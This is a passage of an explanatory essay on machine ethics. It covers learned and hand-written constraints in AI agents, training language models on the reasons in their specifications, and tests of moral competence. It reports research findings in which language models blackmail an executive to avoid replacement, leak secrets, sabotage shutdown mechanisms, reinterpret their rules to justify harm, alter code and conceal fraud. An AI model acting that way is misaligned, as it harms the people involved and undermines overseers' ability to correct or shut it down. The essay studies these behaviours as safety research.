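Here *r* is the reward for the latest step and *V* is the value of the position it leads to. The subscript *C* marks quantities for the constraint and *R* marks those for the game. The user sets λ, the weight on the constraint. For moderate values of λ, the orchestrator learned to use the constraint policy whenever a ghost was frightened and the reward policy the rest of the time. This is sensible because Pac-Man can break the rule only while a ghost is frightened. An observer can also see which policy is in use at each moment.

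However, knowing which policy is active does not explain its moves, and Noothigattu and colleagues admit that the policies may not be readable. The behaviour also depends sharply on λ. The agent ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or less and almost none when it was above 0.22. The constraint enters the score as a penalty, so the agent stops violating it at some threshold, much as the shopper stops stealing when *q* rises above 0.3.

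Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, set out to recover the prices themselves. A *soft constraint* is a rule that people will break at a cost, such as a speed limit on the way to a hospital. Their method assumes that the observer already knows the reward for the task and the demonstrators' behaviour. It then looks for the penalties that would best explain why the demonstrators don't simply do what the task rewards:

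$$\text{reward people act on} = \text{task reward} - \text{penalties}$$

Suppose each step across a grid loses 4 points. A short route to the goal takes four steps and crosses a blue square, while a detour takes six. The method assumes that the odds of people choosing one route over another are *e* raised to the difference in total reward. With no penalty for the blue square, people would choose the short route by about 3,000 to 1, since it loses 8 fewer points. If nine demonstrators in ten take the detour, the blue square must carry a penalty of 8 + ln 9, or about 10.2. If all of them take it, a penalty of 15 would fit the record well, and one of 1,000 would fit it slightly better. The record then can't show whether blue squares are penalised or absolutely forbidden.

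In tests on randomly generated grids, the method almost never inferred a penalty where none existed, even from few demonstrations. Glazier and colleagues counted only these false alarms, not the constraints the method missed, because a forbidden square far from any sensible route does not affect the demonstrations. Ignoring missed constraints is fair in a path-finding test, but they matter more in ethics. Decent people rarely come close to the worst acts, so a record of their conduct may contain little evidence that those acts are forbidden.

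Glazier and colleagues also transferred the penalties learned in one grid to an agent in another, where the coloured squares, start and goal were rearranged. Across 50 such grids, this agent did better and learned faster than one that started from scratch. Glazier and colleagues say the Pac-Man system cannot extract and transfer its constraints in this way. They also criticise Wu and Lin's method, which compares a robot's actions with how often people take them, because it needs thresholds set by hand and they expect it to find many constraints that do not exist.

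Both hybrids relied on features that researchers had chosen. One of the four features in the Pac-Man reward function was the number of ghosts eaten, so the rule was nearly built in. *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Peschl, 2021) did without hand-made features. In a simulated burning warehouse, an agent earned reward for staying on one square, which could stand for any useful task. Ten human demonstrations mostly showed lost workers being picked up instead. A neural network learned a second reward function from these demonstrations. When that function had a weight of 0.1, the agent both saved workers and did its task. The norm was still separate from the task, but it was now inside a neural network and as hard to read as Guarini's rules.

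In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein wrote the ethics by hand instead of having the system learn them from examples. The developer states a moral principle in a separate module, and the system looks for the best policy for a task among those that satisfy it. The developer can then calculate a "price of morality", the largest loss in value that obeying the principle causes from any starting point. In the shop with a 10% chance of getting caught, the best policy has a value of 50 and the best honest policy has a value of 30, so the price of morality is 20. If no policy satisfies the principle, the developer finds out before the system acts. In a user study, planning and robotics experts made fewer errors and needed less time with this method than when they changed the system's decision model directly.

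In these systems, the written principle directly limits what the system can choose, whereas the specifications developers write for language models influence their behavior mostly through training.

### Norms nobody encoded

Abel and colleagues object that a system cannot reason about a norm that nobody encoded. They were criticizing a robot architecture that Scheutz designed with Briggs before his paper with Arnold and Kasenberg. Before obeying a command, the robot checks a list of conditions, such as whether it knows how to carry out the task and whether doing so would violate a principle. If it can prove that the task is unsafe, it refuses. But if its principles cover only fire and falling objects, it has no principle on which to refuse a command that would expose someone's medical records. Abel and colleagues would prefer a system that treats the right ethical objective as uncertain.

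MedEthEx has a milder form of the same limit. It can learn how its three duties rank, but it can't add a fourth. If the patient's refusal put other people at risk of infection, the program would need a duty of justice, which a person would have to add. Arnold and colleagues can reply that their hybrid learns new norms from instruction and observation. It then faces the usual problems of learning from examples, because several norms may fit its observations, but it has the advantage that people can read the norm it learns.

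Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, who wrote obligations in a formal logic, noted that it was still an open challenge to keep a robot's reasoning sound when the people around it didn't meet those obligations. A robot that is certain a visitor will wait his turn, because he ought to, may plan badly when he cuts in line.

### Judging when a rule applies

Someone or something must also decide when a readable rule applies. The MedEthEx rule depends on whether a refusal is fully autonomous. To judge that, someone has to find out whether the patient understands his condition, whether his family is pressing him, and whether pain or medication is affecting him. Aristotle raised a similar difficulty when he wrote that "judgment depends on perception". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* connects this remark with his view that no theory can fully address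 every particular case. In MedEthEx, a person assesses the patient's situation and enters the scores. A system working on its own would probably need a trained network to make that assessment.

Suppose the hospital gives the invented triage assistant the rule "greatest need first" and trains a network to estimate need from the 200 ordinary cases, in which need and the risk of a complaint always went together. The network could learn to estimate the risk of a complaint and report it as need. The assistant would then still leave the unconscious man with no relatives until last, even though an inspector who read the rule would find nothing wrong with it.

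The separation does give the hospital something narrower to check. Before the assistant makes any decisions, the hospital can show the network a set of patients and compare its estimates of need with those of experienced doctors. If the network rates the unconscious man below a man with a broken wrist and an angry family, the estimate of need is wrong, and the hospital can retrain the network without changing the rule. The check catches this error only if someone thinks to include the unconscious man in the set.

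## The view that systems should learn the reasons with the examples

A hospital can keep the rule "greatest need first" in a separate module, but a language model has no such module. One network produces all its answers, so its developer has to train the norms into that network. Developers do this mostly with demonstrations and ratings, neither of which includes the reason an answer is good.

A *model specification* is a document in which a developer states how a model should behave and, in some cases, why. Examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. Developers usually apply such a document by fine-tuning the model on conversations that conform to it. The reasons in the document then affect which conversations the model is trained on, but the model may never be trained on the reasons themselves.

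Some researchers want to train the model on the reasons as well. They hope that a model that has learned why a rule exists will behave well in cases the rule doesn't cover.

### Two reasons for preferring cream cheese

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) add a stage before fine-tuning that trains the model on synthetic documents discussing its specification. These documents include internal memos, research reports, blog posts and case studies, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*.

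Li and colleagues' simplest experiment uses chat transcripts that express preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable things, like American things, or just like cream cheese. The researchers took two copies of a small Llama model that had not yet been trained to chat. They trained one copy on documents that explained the preferences by affordability and the other on documents that explained them by American identity. They then trained both copies on the same transcripts.

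Afterwards, the affordability copy consistently preferred cheaper items in fields such as art, transport and fashion. The America copy endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

This is direct evidence of underdetermination in a trained network. The two copies saw identical examples, so the examples can't explain why they differ. Like the 200 ordinary triage cases, the cheese transcripts don't distinguish between the two objectives, and the documents have the same role as the observer's starting odds. A hospital could try the same method by having its assistant read, before seeing any cases, that staff put the sickest first because delay harms them most.

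There is a simpler explanation for part of the result. Documents in praise of American things might make a model more pro-American whatever it later learns about cheese. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, an independent study, checked for this by training models with and without each ingredient. If *T* is how strongly a model expresses the value, the quantity of interest is

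$$T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{cheese only}} - T_{\text{documents only}} + T_{\text{neither}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *T* is 0.50 when the model trains on neither the documents nor the cheese examples, 0.52 with the cheese examples only, 0.60 with the documents only and 0.70 with both. The documents add 0.10 by themselves but 0.18 when the model also trains on the cheese examples. Only the extra 0.08, which depends on the combination, shows that the documents changed what the model learned from the examples.

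Baines and colleagues calculated this for six models and both values. Of the twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Their Llama model showed the largest effect for America (0.16) and none for affordability. They call the effects small and inconsistent, though they had only one training run per condition and lacked some of the original data and scoring code. Li and colleagues used four runs and found that models trained on both the documents and the cheese data generalised better than models trained on the documents alone.

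Baines and colleagues got a much clearer effect in a fictional world they invented, in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages under one of two objectives. Under Charter, the work goes to the qualified crew that has had the fewest runs that year, with several tie-breaks, and price is irrelevant. Under Coin, it goes to the cheapest crew. They trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents about one objective or the other. Every copy then learned from the same 8,192 examples, in which the right crew under Charter was also the cheapest.

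When later choices separated the two objectives, the Charter copy followed the Charter 90% of the time and the Coin copy chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This closely resembles the triage problem, with fairness and price in place of need and complaints, and here the documents determined which objective the model learned.

### The agent that learns it will be replaced

The main safety claims for teaching reasons rest on tests from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in 2025. In the best-known test, a language model plays Alex, an email agent at a fictional company, and Alex can send messages without human approval. The emails reveal that an executive, Kyle, plans to replace Alex later that day and is having an affair. Alex can let the replacement go ahead or threaten to expose the affair. In another test, Alex works for a military contractor and can leak secret blueprints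 to a competitor.

Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, varying whether the model was threatened with replacement and whether it had a goal, such as serving American interests, that conflicted with the company's new direction. Either pressure alone was enough to produce harmful behaviour, and there was none when both were absent. In the blackmail test with both pressures, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 did so 80% of the time, and Llama 4 Maverick never did.

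The rates are so high partly because Anthropic closed off the harmless options. The emails imply that colleagues have already failed to change Kyle's mind, that nobody can reach the chief executive or the board in time, and that Kyle's likely successors agree with him. Models generally chose an ethical route when they had one, and Anthropic knew of no such incident in real use. Small details of the prompt may also matter a lot. thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* quotes Wyatt Walls on a test suggesting that the self-preservation depended on a single line of the model's instructions. Walls still found that worrying, since many real instructions will be badly written.

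The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an email agent would blackmail anyone. The tests are more useful for comparing training methods, because misconduct is common enough to measure and the scene looks very different from the ordinary conversations on which developers train their models.

### What the documents added

Li and colleagues wrote a specification about self-preservation. It explains how fear of shutdown can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the argument that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two Qwen models on documents about the specification and then on single-turn conversations that conformed to it. For comparison, they trained other copies only on the conversations, which included written reasoning before each answer. The table gives rates of misconduct and the rates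 Baines and colleagues measured when they retested the released models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Retested | Qwen3-32B | Retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on the specification | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations with written reasoning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

For Qwen2.5, the documents made a very large difference. Baines and colleagues repeated the training themselves and got 6% with the documents and 44% without, so the result does not depend on one set of trained models. For Qwen3, the conversations produced most of the reduction, and in the retest the documents lowered the rate by only about three more percentage points.

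The subject of the specification also matters. It covers self-preservation and protecting one's goals, exactly the motives that the test tries to provoke. The conversations looked nothing like the email scene, but the documents directly addressed its central temptation. A developer who hadn't foreseen that temptation could not have written them.

The advantage also shrank as the number of conversations grew. Li and colleagues kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer conversations to reach the same rate of misconduct. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the conversations had no written reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did. But with enough conversations that included written reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents. Both versions' misconduct rates were then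 close to zero, so the test could no longer show a difference between them. A harder test might still show one. Or learning the reasons may mainly reduce the number of examples a system needs, in which case a developer with plenty of good examples would gain little from adding them.

Real training data also contains mistakes, so Baines and colleagues replaced some of the conversations with ones that broke the specification. With 2% replaced, the Qwen2.5 model trained on the documents misbehaved 31% of the time, up from 6%, compared with 65% for the model trained without them. With 20% replaced, the model trained on the documents misbehaved 67% of the time, the same rate as before any of this training. Qwen3 returned to its starting rate only when 80% of the conversations broke the specification.

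The original paper presented midtraining as more robust to such examples. Baines and colleagues point out that the paper's chart for Qwen2.5 starts at about 50% misconduct with no bad examples present, which leaves the curve little room to rise, although the paper's main result for the same condition is 5%.

### Rules, reasons and more rules

Anthropic's constitution relies more on explaining values and cultivating judgement, while OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on explicit rules. Developers have mostly settled such choices by philosophical argument, according to Li and colleagues, who tried to test the approaches instead.

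Both sides have a plausible case. Suppose the hospital's specification includes the rule "greatest need first". A man who has just taken an overdose has a normal pulse and blood pressure, so a model that had learned only the rule might leave him waiting. The hospital could add a subrule that overdoses are urgent even when the readings are normal. Or it could explain that the rule exists because some patients will get much worse if they wait. The explanation could also cover patients no subrule mentions, but it is vaguer, and a model could misjudge who will get worse.

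Li and colleagues wrote three specifications with the same five core rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the values and motives behind each rule, and the third instead added enough subrules to match the second in length. They trained Qwen models on the same amount of data for each specification.

Adding either subrules or reasons to the bare rules reduced misconduct. Reasons did more than subrules to prevent what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5, the misuse rate was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. In Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

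That finding supports teaching reasons, but not the broader claim that reasons beat rules. More detailed rules also helped, and an inspector can check whether a model has followed a rule. The measure of policy misuse comes from the reasoning that the models wrote, so it can show that they stopped offering a bad justification, but it is weaker evidence that the justification stopped influencing them.

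### Refusals that explain themselves

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic tried to stop its models from failing these tests. Claude 4's training in good conduct had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, with ratings but without tools such as an email account. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this training did not cover situations like those in the tests, so the model fell back on what it had absorbed from general text, treating the test as the start of a dramatic story and behaving as an AI in such a story might.

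Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on scenes similar to those in the tests. They used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenes in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it by unethical means, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI declined. Fine-tuning on these reduced Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misconduct, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts by the score of Anthropic's preference model, which stands in for human ratings, worked even less well. The researchers think these scores were a poor measure of conduct in this kind of scene.

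They then generated new responses under an extra instruction that told the AI, among other things, to acknowledge uncertainty, oppose deception and work within established rules. They deleted the instruction before training. The AI still declined in every transcript they kept, but it discussed its ethical obligations instead of just continuing its task. Training on the best of these sets cut misconduct to about 3%.

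The examples in both sets showed the right action, so the fall from 15% to 3% must come from something else in the responses. Kutasov and colleagues attribute it to the admirable reasoning. They mean the explanation in the visible reply, because the transcripts did not contain the private reasoning that some models produce before they answer. However, the extra instruction may also have changed other things, such as how openly the AI raised a concern or how readily it left a decision to people.

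The most efficient training set looked much less like the test. In it, a user, rather than Claude, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Claude gives a thoughtful answer in line with the constitution. Three million tokens of this advice did as well as about 85 million tokens of scenes built to resemble the test.

How Kutasov and colleagues made the advice complicates the claim that the reasons caused the improvement. In the last step, Claude reread each conversation next to the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. When they skipped this step, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than the original 22%. The drafts presumably also contained ethical reasoning, since Claude wrote them under an instruction to follow the constitution. If so, adding reasons did little to reduce misconduct unless the reasons were good.

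Training on scenes close to the test reduced misconduct on the test but not on held-out measures from automated audits, which covered a wider range of behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models that Anthropic trained on such scenes, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenes. The training had made the test less useful as a warning sign while much of the misconduct remained. The model trained on advice did better on the wider measures too, which is the best evidence in the study that it had learned something general.

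Anthropic has used these methods on every Claude model since Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the original tests. Kutasov and colleagues do not take this as a guarantee of safety or claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack where its training encourages that. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, acknowledge substantial progress on the blackmail tests but report other failures in newer models from several developers, such as secretly altering code and helping to conceal fraud.

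### Knowing a specification and following it

A model could learn to recite its specification without adopting it. Kutasov and colleagues tested for this in models they had trained on documents about the constitution. Models that recalled more of the constitution also gave better answers to open questions about values and resorted to blackmail less often. They infer that the models had "somewhat" internalised the constitution. The inference is reasonable, but a larger and better set of documents could improve both recall and conduct without one causing the other.

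They also found a discrepancy that fits this view less well. The models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and the gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude. Some of the good conduct seems to depend on the model playing a character called Claude, which it does not always do.

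A team at Google DeepMind adapted both methods to Gemini 3 Flash. The trained models could list the intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. Example conversations improved conduct on all four safety tests. Documents helped on most of them, but only after many weeks without positive results. This is useful support from a competitor, though it favours examples at least as much as documents.

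The Google DeepMind team also ran into underdetermination by accident. It wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so it wrote examples of the model doing this. Each example was sensible by itself, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?".

Baines and colleagues show how much a model's conduct can differ from what it recites. In their trading world, they replaced 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous examples, or 2%, with examples that favoured the cheapest crew over the one the Charter required. The model that had read 190 million tokens about the Charter then followed it 13% of the time instead of 90%. Yet in conversation it knew the Charter's clauses as well as before and still claimed to prefer following rules to making profits.

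In another experiment, Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning on ambiguous tasks instead of examples. A model that wrote out its reasoning sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew. They couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

Documents also helped less than their advocates hope with rules that were missing from the fine-tuning examples. Two of the Charter's seven clauses appeared only in the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed these clauses 53% of the time after training on the documents, against 19% for a model trained on unrelated text. For one of the Gemma models, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when Baines and colleagues removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. If this holds elsewhere, some of what looks like learning from reasons is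 learning from examples inside the documents.

Later training can also erase the lesson. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the advantage of teaching values through documents disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction training. Kutasov and colleagues, however, found that the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning in a small Claude model. But they had chosen tasks that also train a model to be harmless, so the later training reinforced what the documents taught.

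In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI trained copies of a model about the size of its o4-mini on some 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well or, for comparison, about AIs that behaved badly. It then trained the copies on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training. On questions similar to the documents, the copies differed as expected. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, their average scores were about the same as those of a copy trained on neither set. On several chat tests, both sets of documents improved behavior, and on one of them the documents about badly behaved AIs helped more.

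These were stories about AIs rather than explanations of the model's own specification, so the experiment does not replicate Li's. It does suggest, as OpenAI itself points out, that documents about AI conduct may instead help by making the subject more prominent to the model, whatever lesson they teach. The cheese and trading experiments count against this as a complete explanation, because in them the content of the documents determined how the model behaved.

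Methods other than teaching reasons can also produce broad improvement. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios designed to encourage beneficial traits improved conduct across dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training didn't cover.

### From better conduct to better motives

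Li and colleagues say they aim to get a model to do "the right thing for the right reasons", but both they and Kutasov and colleagues mostly measured whether it does the right thing. Anthropic staff and fellows ran both studies, and the one by Kutasov and colleagues concerns Anthropic's own product. The outside checks support the effect on conduct in the blackmail tests, at least for Qwen2.5, but do not establish the model's motives.

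One rival explanation is that the trained models recognise the test. In the original study, Anthropic asked Claude to state whether it was in a test or a real situation before it acted, and Claude misbehaved less when it said it was in a test. A model trained on a lot of text about AIs facing shutdown might recognise such a scene more easily. OpenAI warns that midtraining in general could improve scores this way and recommends that researchers control for it. The advice data is less open to this objection because it contains no scene of an AI in danger. Kutasov and colleagues also used models that had finished their general training before Anthropic published the test, so those models could not have learned about it from published accounts, though they could still have recognised the story as contrived.

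The order of training may matter too. In the LessWrong discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one commenter argued that a model should learn its specification before it has any concept of itself. A model that already has one might conclude that its developers want it to display certain traits and that it should act as if it had them. A co-author replied that midtraining normally comes before the model learns to chat, but that the team had used models that could already chat for the blackmail tests because it wanted to know whether the method would help models like those in use. The worry therefore applies most to the blackmail tests, which produced the most striking safety result.

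Another difficulty is that training on good reasons teaches a system to produce them, whatever its objective. If a hospital trains its assistant on decisions that come with thoughtful explanations about patients' needs, the assistant will learn to write such explanations whether it cares about those needs or about the doctors' approval.

Raising the cost of good conduct can reveal differences between models that their explanations do not. Baines and colleagues varied how much more the Charter's crew cost than the cheapest one. One model had read about the Charter and then trained only on ambiguous examples, and it kept choosing the Charter's crew as the price rose. Another had also seen 2% conflicting examples. It talked about the Charter in much the same way, but abandoned it increasingly often at higher prices.

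## Whether moral tests reveal a motive

A hospital might test an assistant on thousands of moral questions and find that it answers nearly all of them well. Some people would take this as evidence of a good motive. If the assistant is fair, honest and careful in enough different situations, the most likely explanation may be that it aims at roughly what its designer wanted. Others reply that an assistant with a different objective would pass the same tests, because it has learned in training which answers people approve of.

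Current models do well at moral argument. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* judges them probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. In *A moral Turing test*, participants read justifications for choices and guessed whether a person or a language model wrote each one. They did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time, and overall they agreed with the models' justifications about as readily as with the human ones. The result is close to the standard Berberich and Diepold set for calling a machine moral, though the test covers only what a model writes.

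### Performance and competence

In a paper in *Nature* in February 2026, Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, argued that such results do not show what people take them to show. Co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, explained their central distinction to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. *Moral performance* means producing morally appropriate outputs, while *moral competence* means producing them based on morally relevant considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated what speakers know about their language from how they use it on a given occasion.

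A test that scores only outputs faces what Haas and colleagues call the *facsimile problem*. As *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises it, a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments. A model trained on thousands of essays on patient autonomy can write another one, whether or not autonomy influences what it does next.

Tests written for people are a poor way to detect a facsimile, because models have been trained on both the tests and the commentary on them. Haas and colleagues want adversarial questions that models have not seen, such as one involving artificial insemination and a very unusual family relationship, to catch a model that guesses what the questioner wants to hear. They also want testers to repeat each question in different words and formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice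 and short-answer form. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* found that subtle changes to the labels in a dilemma could change the moral preferences a model seemed to have.

Other tests would look for positive signs of competence. Testers would change one detail of a case at a time, including some details that matter morally and some that don't. For example, a competent model should usually judge a lie to one's spouse more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but the day of the week shouldn't affect its answer.

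A model could pass all these tests without having a good motive. A triage assistant could identify all the morally relevant facts about two patients and use them to predict which choice the doctors will praise. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) distinguish the ability to understand moral reasons from the ability to act on them, and say that language models are far better at the first.

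### Two attempts to measure competence

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a minimal condition for weighing values against each other. A model that judges disloyalty worse than unfairness, and unfairness worse than disrespect, should also judge disloyalty worse than disrespect. If it doesn't, no ranking of the three could have produced its choices.

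Researchers gave five models pairs of short stories, each describing a violation of a different moral principle, and asked which violation was worse. The stories came in six levels of severity, and the researchers presented every pair in both orders, which made 60 sets of choices. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more likely answers fitted a single ranking of the violations. Only 8 sets did so when the researchers required a probability of at least 90% for every choice in the ranking. Reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of these, a violation moved from worst of seven to second least bad.

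When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all the sets, most of the disorder disappeared. Four of the five models then ranked the violations almost identically, with the same ones at the top and bottom as most people choose. But averaging can mislead. Suppose a model calls disloyalty worse than disrespect with probability 0.9 when the disloyal act comes first, and 0.2 when it comes second. The average is 0.55, which looks like a slight preference, but the model is mostly picking whichever story it reads first.

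These results don't show that the models are incapable of weighing values. Wasson and colleagues took the probabilities from the first word or symbol of each answer, before the model could reason, and models that reason first can reach different conclusions. People's moral choices also change with the order of the options. A perfect ranking wouldn't establish competence either, because a process with no moral content could produce one.

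In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that recent tests have made models look worse than they are. They returned to MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should make. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the free-form answers of three leading models scored between 68% and 72% against those lists. When asked to write such lists themselves, the models captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar argue that the earlier scores underestimated the models because a good answer need not mention everything its author knows.

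That criticism of the earlier test is fair, but the new test may be too easy. A small Llama model (8 billion parameters) captured 86%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its free-form answers scored only 54%.

### What published tests cover

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated language models' moral abilities. They searched academic databases between March and July 2025, then followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They classified each paper by the cases it used, the behaviour it examined and how it scored that behaviour.

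| What the researchers did | Papers, out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Evaluated the model's verdicts | 68 |
| Compared its judgements with a reference answer | 52 |
| Asked it to justify its verdicts | 33 |
| Checked consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
| Tested whether it could tell that it needed more information | 3 |
| Gave it raw information and left it to find what mattered | 1 |
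| Tested whether its justifications were the real basis of its verdicts | 0 |

Snoswell and colleagues are especially critical of tests that give the model a summary of the morally relevant facts. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and grading it on the last 1%. In a test question, the model might read that a patient is unconscious and has no relatives. In use, the hospital's assistant might have to notice this in a long list of readings, names and arrival times.

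The zero in the last row is the result most relevant to motives. A model's justification is evidence of a motive only if it is connected to why the model made its choice. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that connection. It examined 13 models and found nearly identical patterns of reasoning across six quite different dilemmas. Some of the models also used reasoning from a high stage of moral development to justify choices from a low one.

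### What a clean record proves

Suppose the hospital runs 3,000 independent tests and its assistant passes every one. If the assistant's true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this clean record is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that probability is 5%:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.001$$

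If the true failure rate were above 0.1%, a clean record would have been less than 5% likely, so the record is compatible with up to about 1,000 failures in a million decisions. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate, so showing with the same confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million would take about 3 million clean tests.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the hospital wrote 100 cases and reworded each one 30 times, and the assistant always treats the rewordings alike, the hospital has effectively run only 100 tests. The upper limit is then about 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million.

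The limit also applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose one real patient in 500 is unconscious and has no relatives, but the test set includes no such patients. The assistant could pass any number of tests from that set and still fail every one of these patients, or 2,000 in a million decisions.

The number of tests matters less for identifying a motive than whether they include cases where rival motives would lead to different choices. Suppose that in 30 of the 3,000 tests, a very sick patient who cannot complain is waiting beside a healthier one whose family will. By the earlier figures, an assistant that aimed to avoid complaints would choose correctly in each of these cases with probability 0.10. Its chance of getting all 30 right would be 0.10 to the power of 30, which is negligible. People who trust good conduct across varied tests are therefore right that such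 tests can rule out some bad motives almost completely.

But an assistant that aims to give the answers its testers approve of would also pass those 30 tests. It would pass any number of further tests, as long as the testers always approved of the right answer. Only cases in which approval and the right answer differ could expose it, such as when the testers are wrong or will never check.

### Changing one feature at a time

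An experiment can separate two motives by changing a feature that they would lead the machine to treat differently and holding everything else fixed, but the feature must be chosen carefully. To test whether the triage assistant is trying to avoid complaints, the hospital might vary whether a patient's relatives are with him. But relatives can also describe his symptoms and call for help if he gets worse, so even an assistant that ranked patients only by need might see him sooner if he were alone.

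It would be better to keep the patients and relatives the same and change only whether the hospital records complaints that day. For the unconscious patient and the man with the broken wrist, the two motives might predict these results:

| Motive | Unconscious patient first, complaints recorded | Unconscious patient first, complaints not recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest need first | 95% | 95% |
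| Avoid a recorded complaint | 10% | 50% |

The 50% assumes that the assistant has no reason to prefer either patient once complaints no longer count. If the hospital observed 60% and 80%, it might conclude that both considerations influenced the assistant. If it observed 95% both times, it could reject complaint avoidance but not a desire for approval. To test for a desire for approval, the hospital could vary which patient the reviewing doctor wants to see first. The doctor's reason would have to be medically irrelevant, such as wanting an easy case before lunch, because an assistant could properly defer to a doctor who knew more about the patients.

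### Self-preservation or unclear instructions

Palisade Research found that some language models, while working through a series of maths problems, sabotaged a mechanism that was about to shut them down. The behaviour looked like self-preservation. In 2025, a team at Google DeepMind tested whether the models were instead trying to finish the maths and did not know which instruction took priority.

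The team's version told Gemini 2.5 Pro to keep requesting problems until there were none left. When it requested the third, a message warned that the next request would shut it down. The team counted the model as compliant only if it made that request immediately, so saving its answers first counted as non-compliance. It ran 1,000 episodes of each version:

| What the model was told | Compliance |
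|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the maths | 100% |

A strong desire to survive should have produced resistance in the last two versions, where shutdown meant permanent replacement or where the model had no unfinished work as another reason to resist. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 episodes of each. Gemini's written reasoning also suggested a motive other than survival. When it failed to comply, it wrote that it needed to finish the task or save its progress, and often that getting past the shutdown might be the real puzzle.

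When the team clarified that shutdown took priority, it also told the model to keep requesting problems, because the model had sometimes stopped acting altogether, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. Part of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from that second change. Finding no resistance in 1,000 episodes is also compatible with a resistance rate of up to 0.3%, and finding none in 500 with a rate of up to 0.6%. The team accepted that the model could have a mild preference for survival that a clear instruction overrides. It claimed only that this test was too sensitive to wording to provide good evidence of such a preference.

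Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. It confirms that the strength and clarity of the instruction to allow shutdown matter. But models were consistently less likely to allow shutdown when that instruction was in the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is harder to explain by confusion about priorities, because the system prompt normally has more authority, so moving the instruction there should have made its priority clearer.

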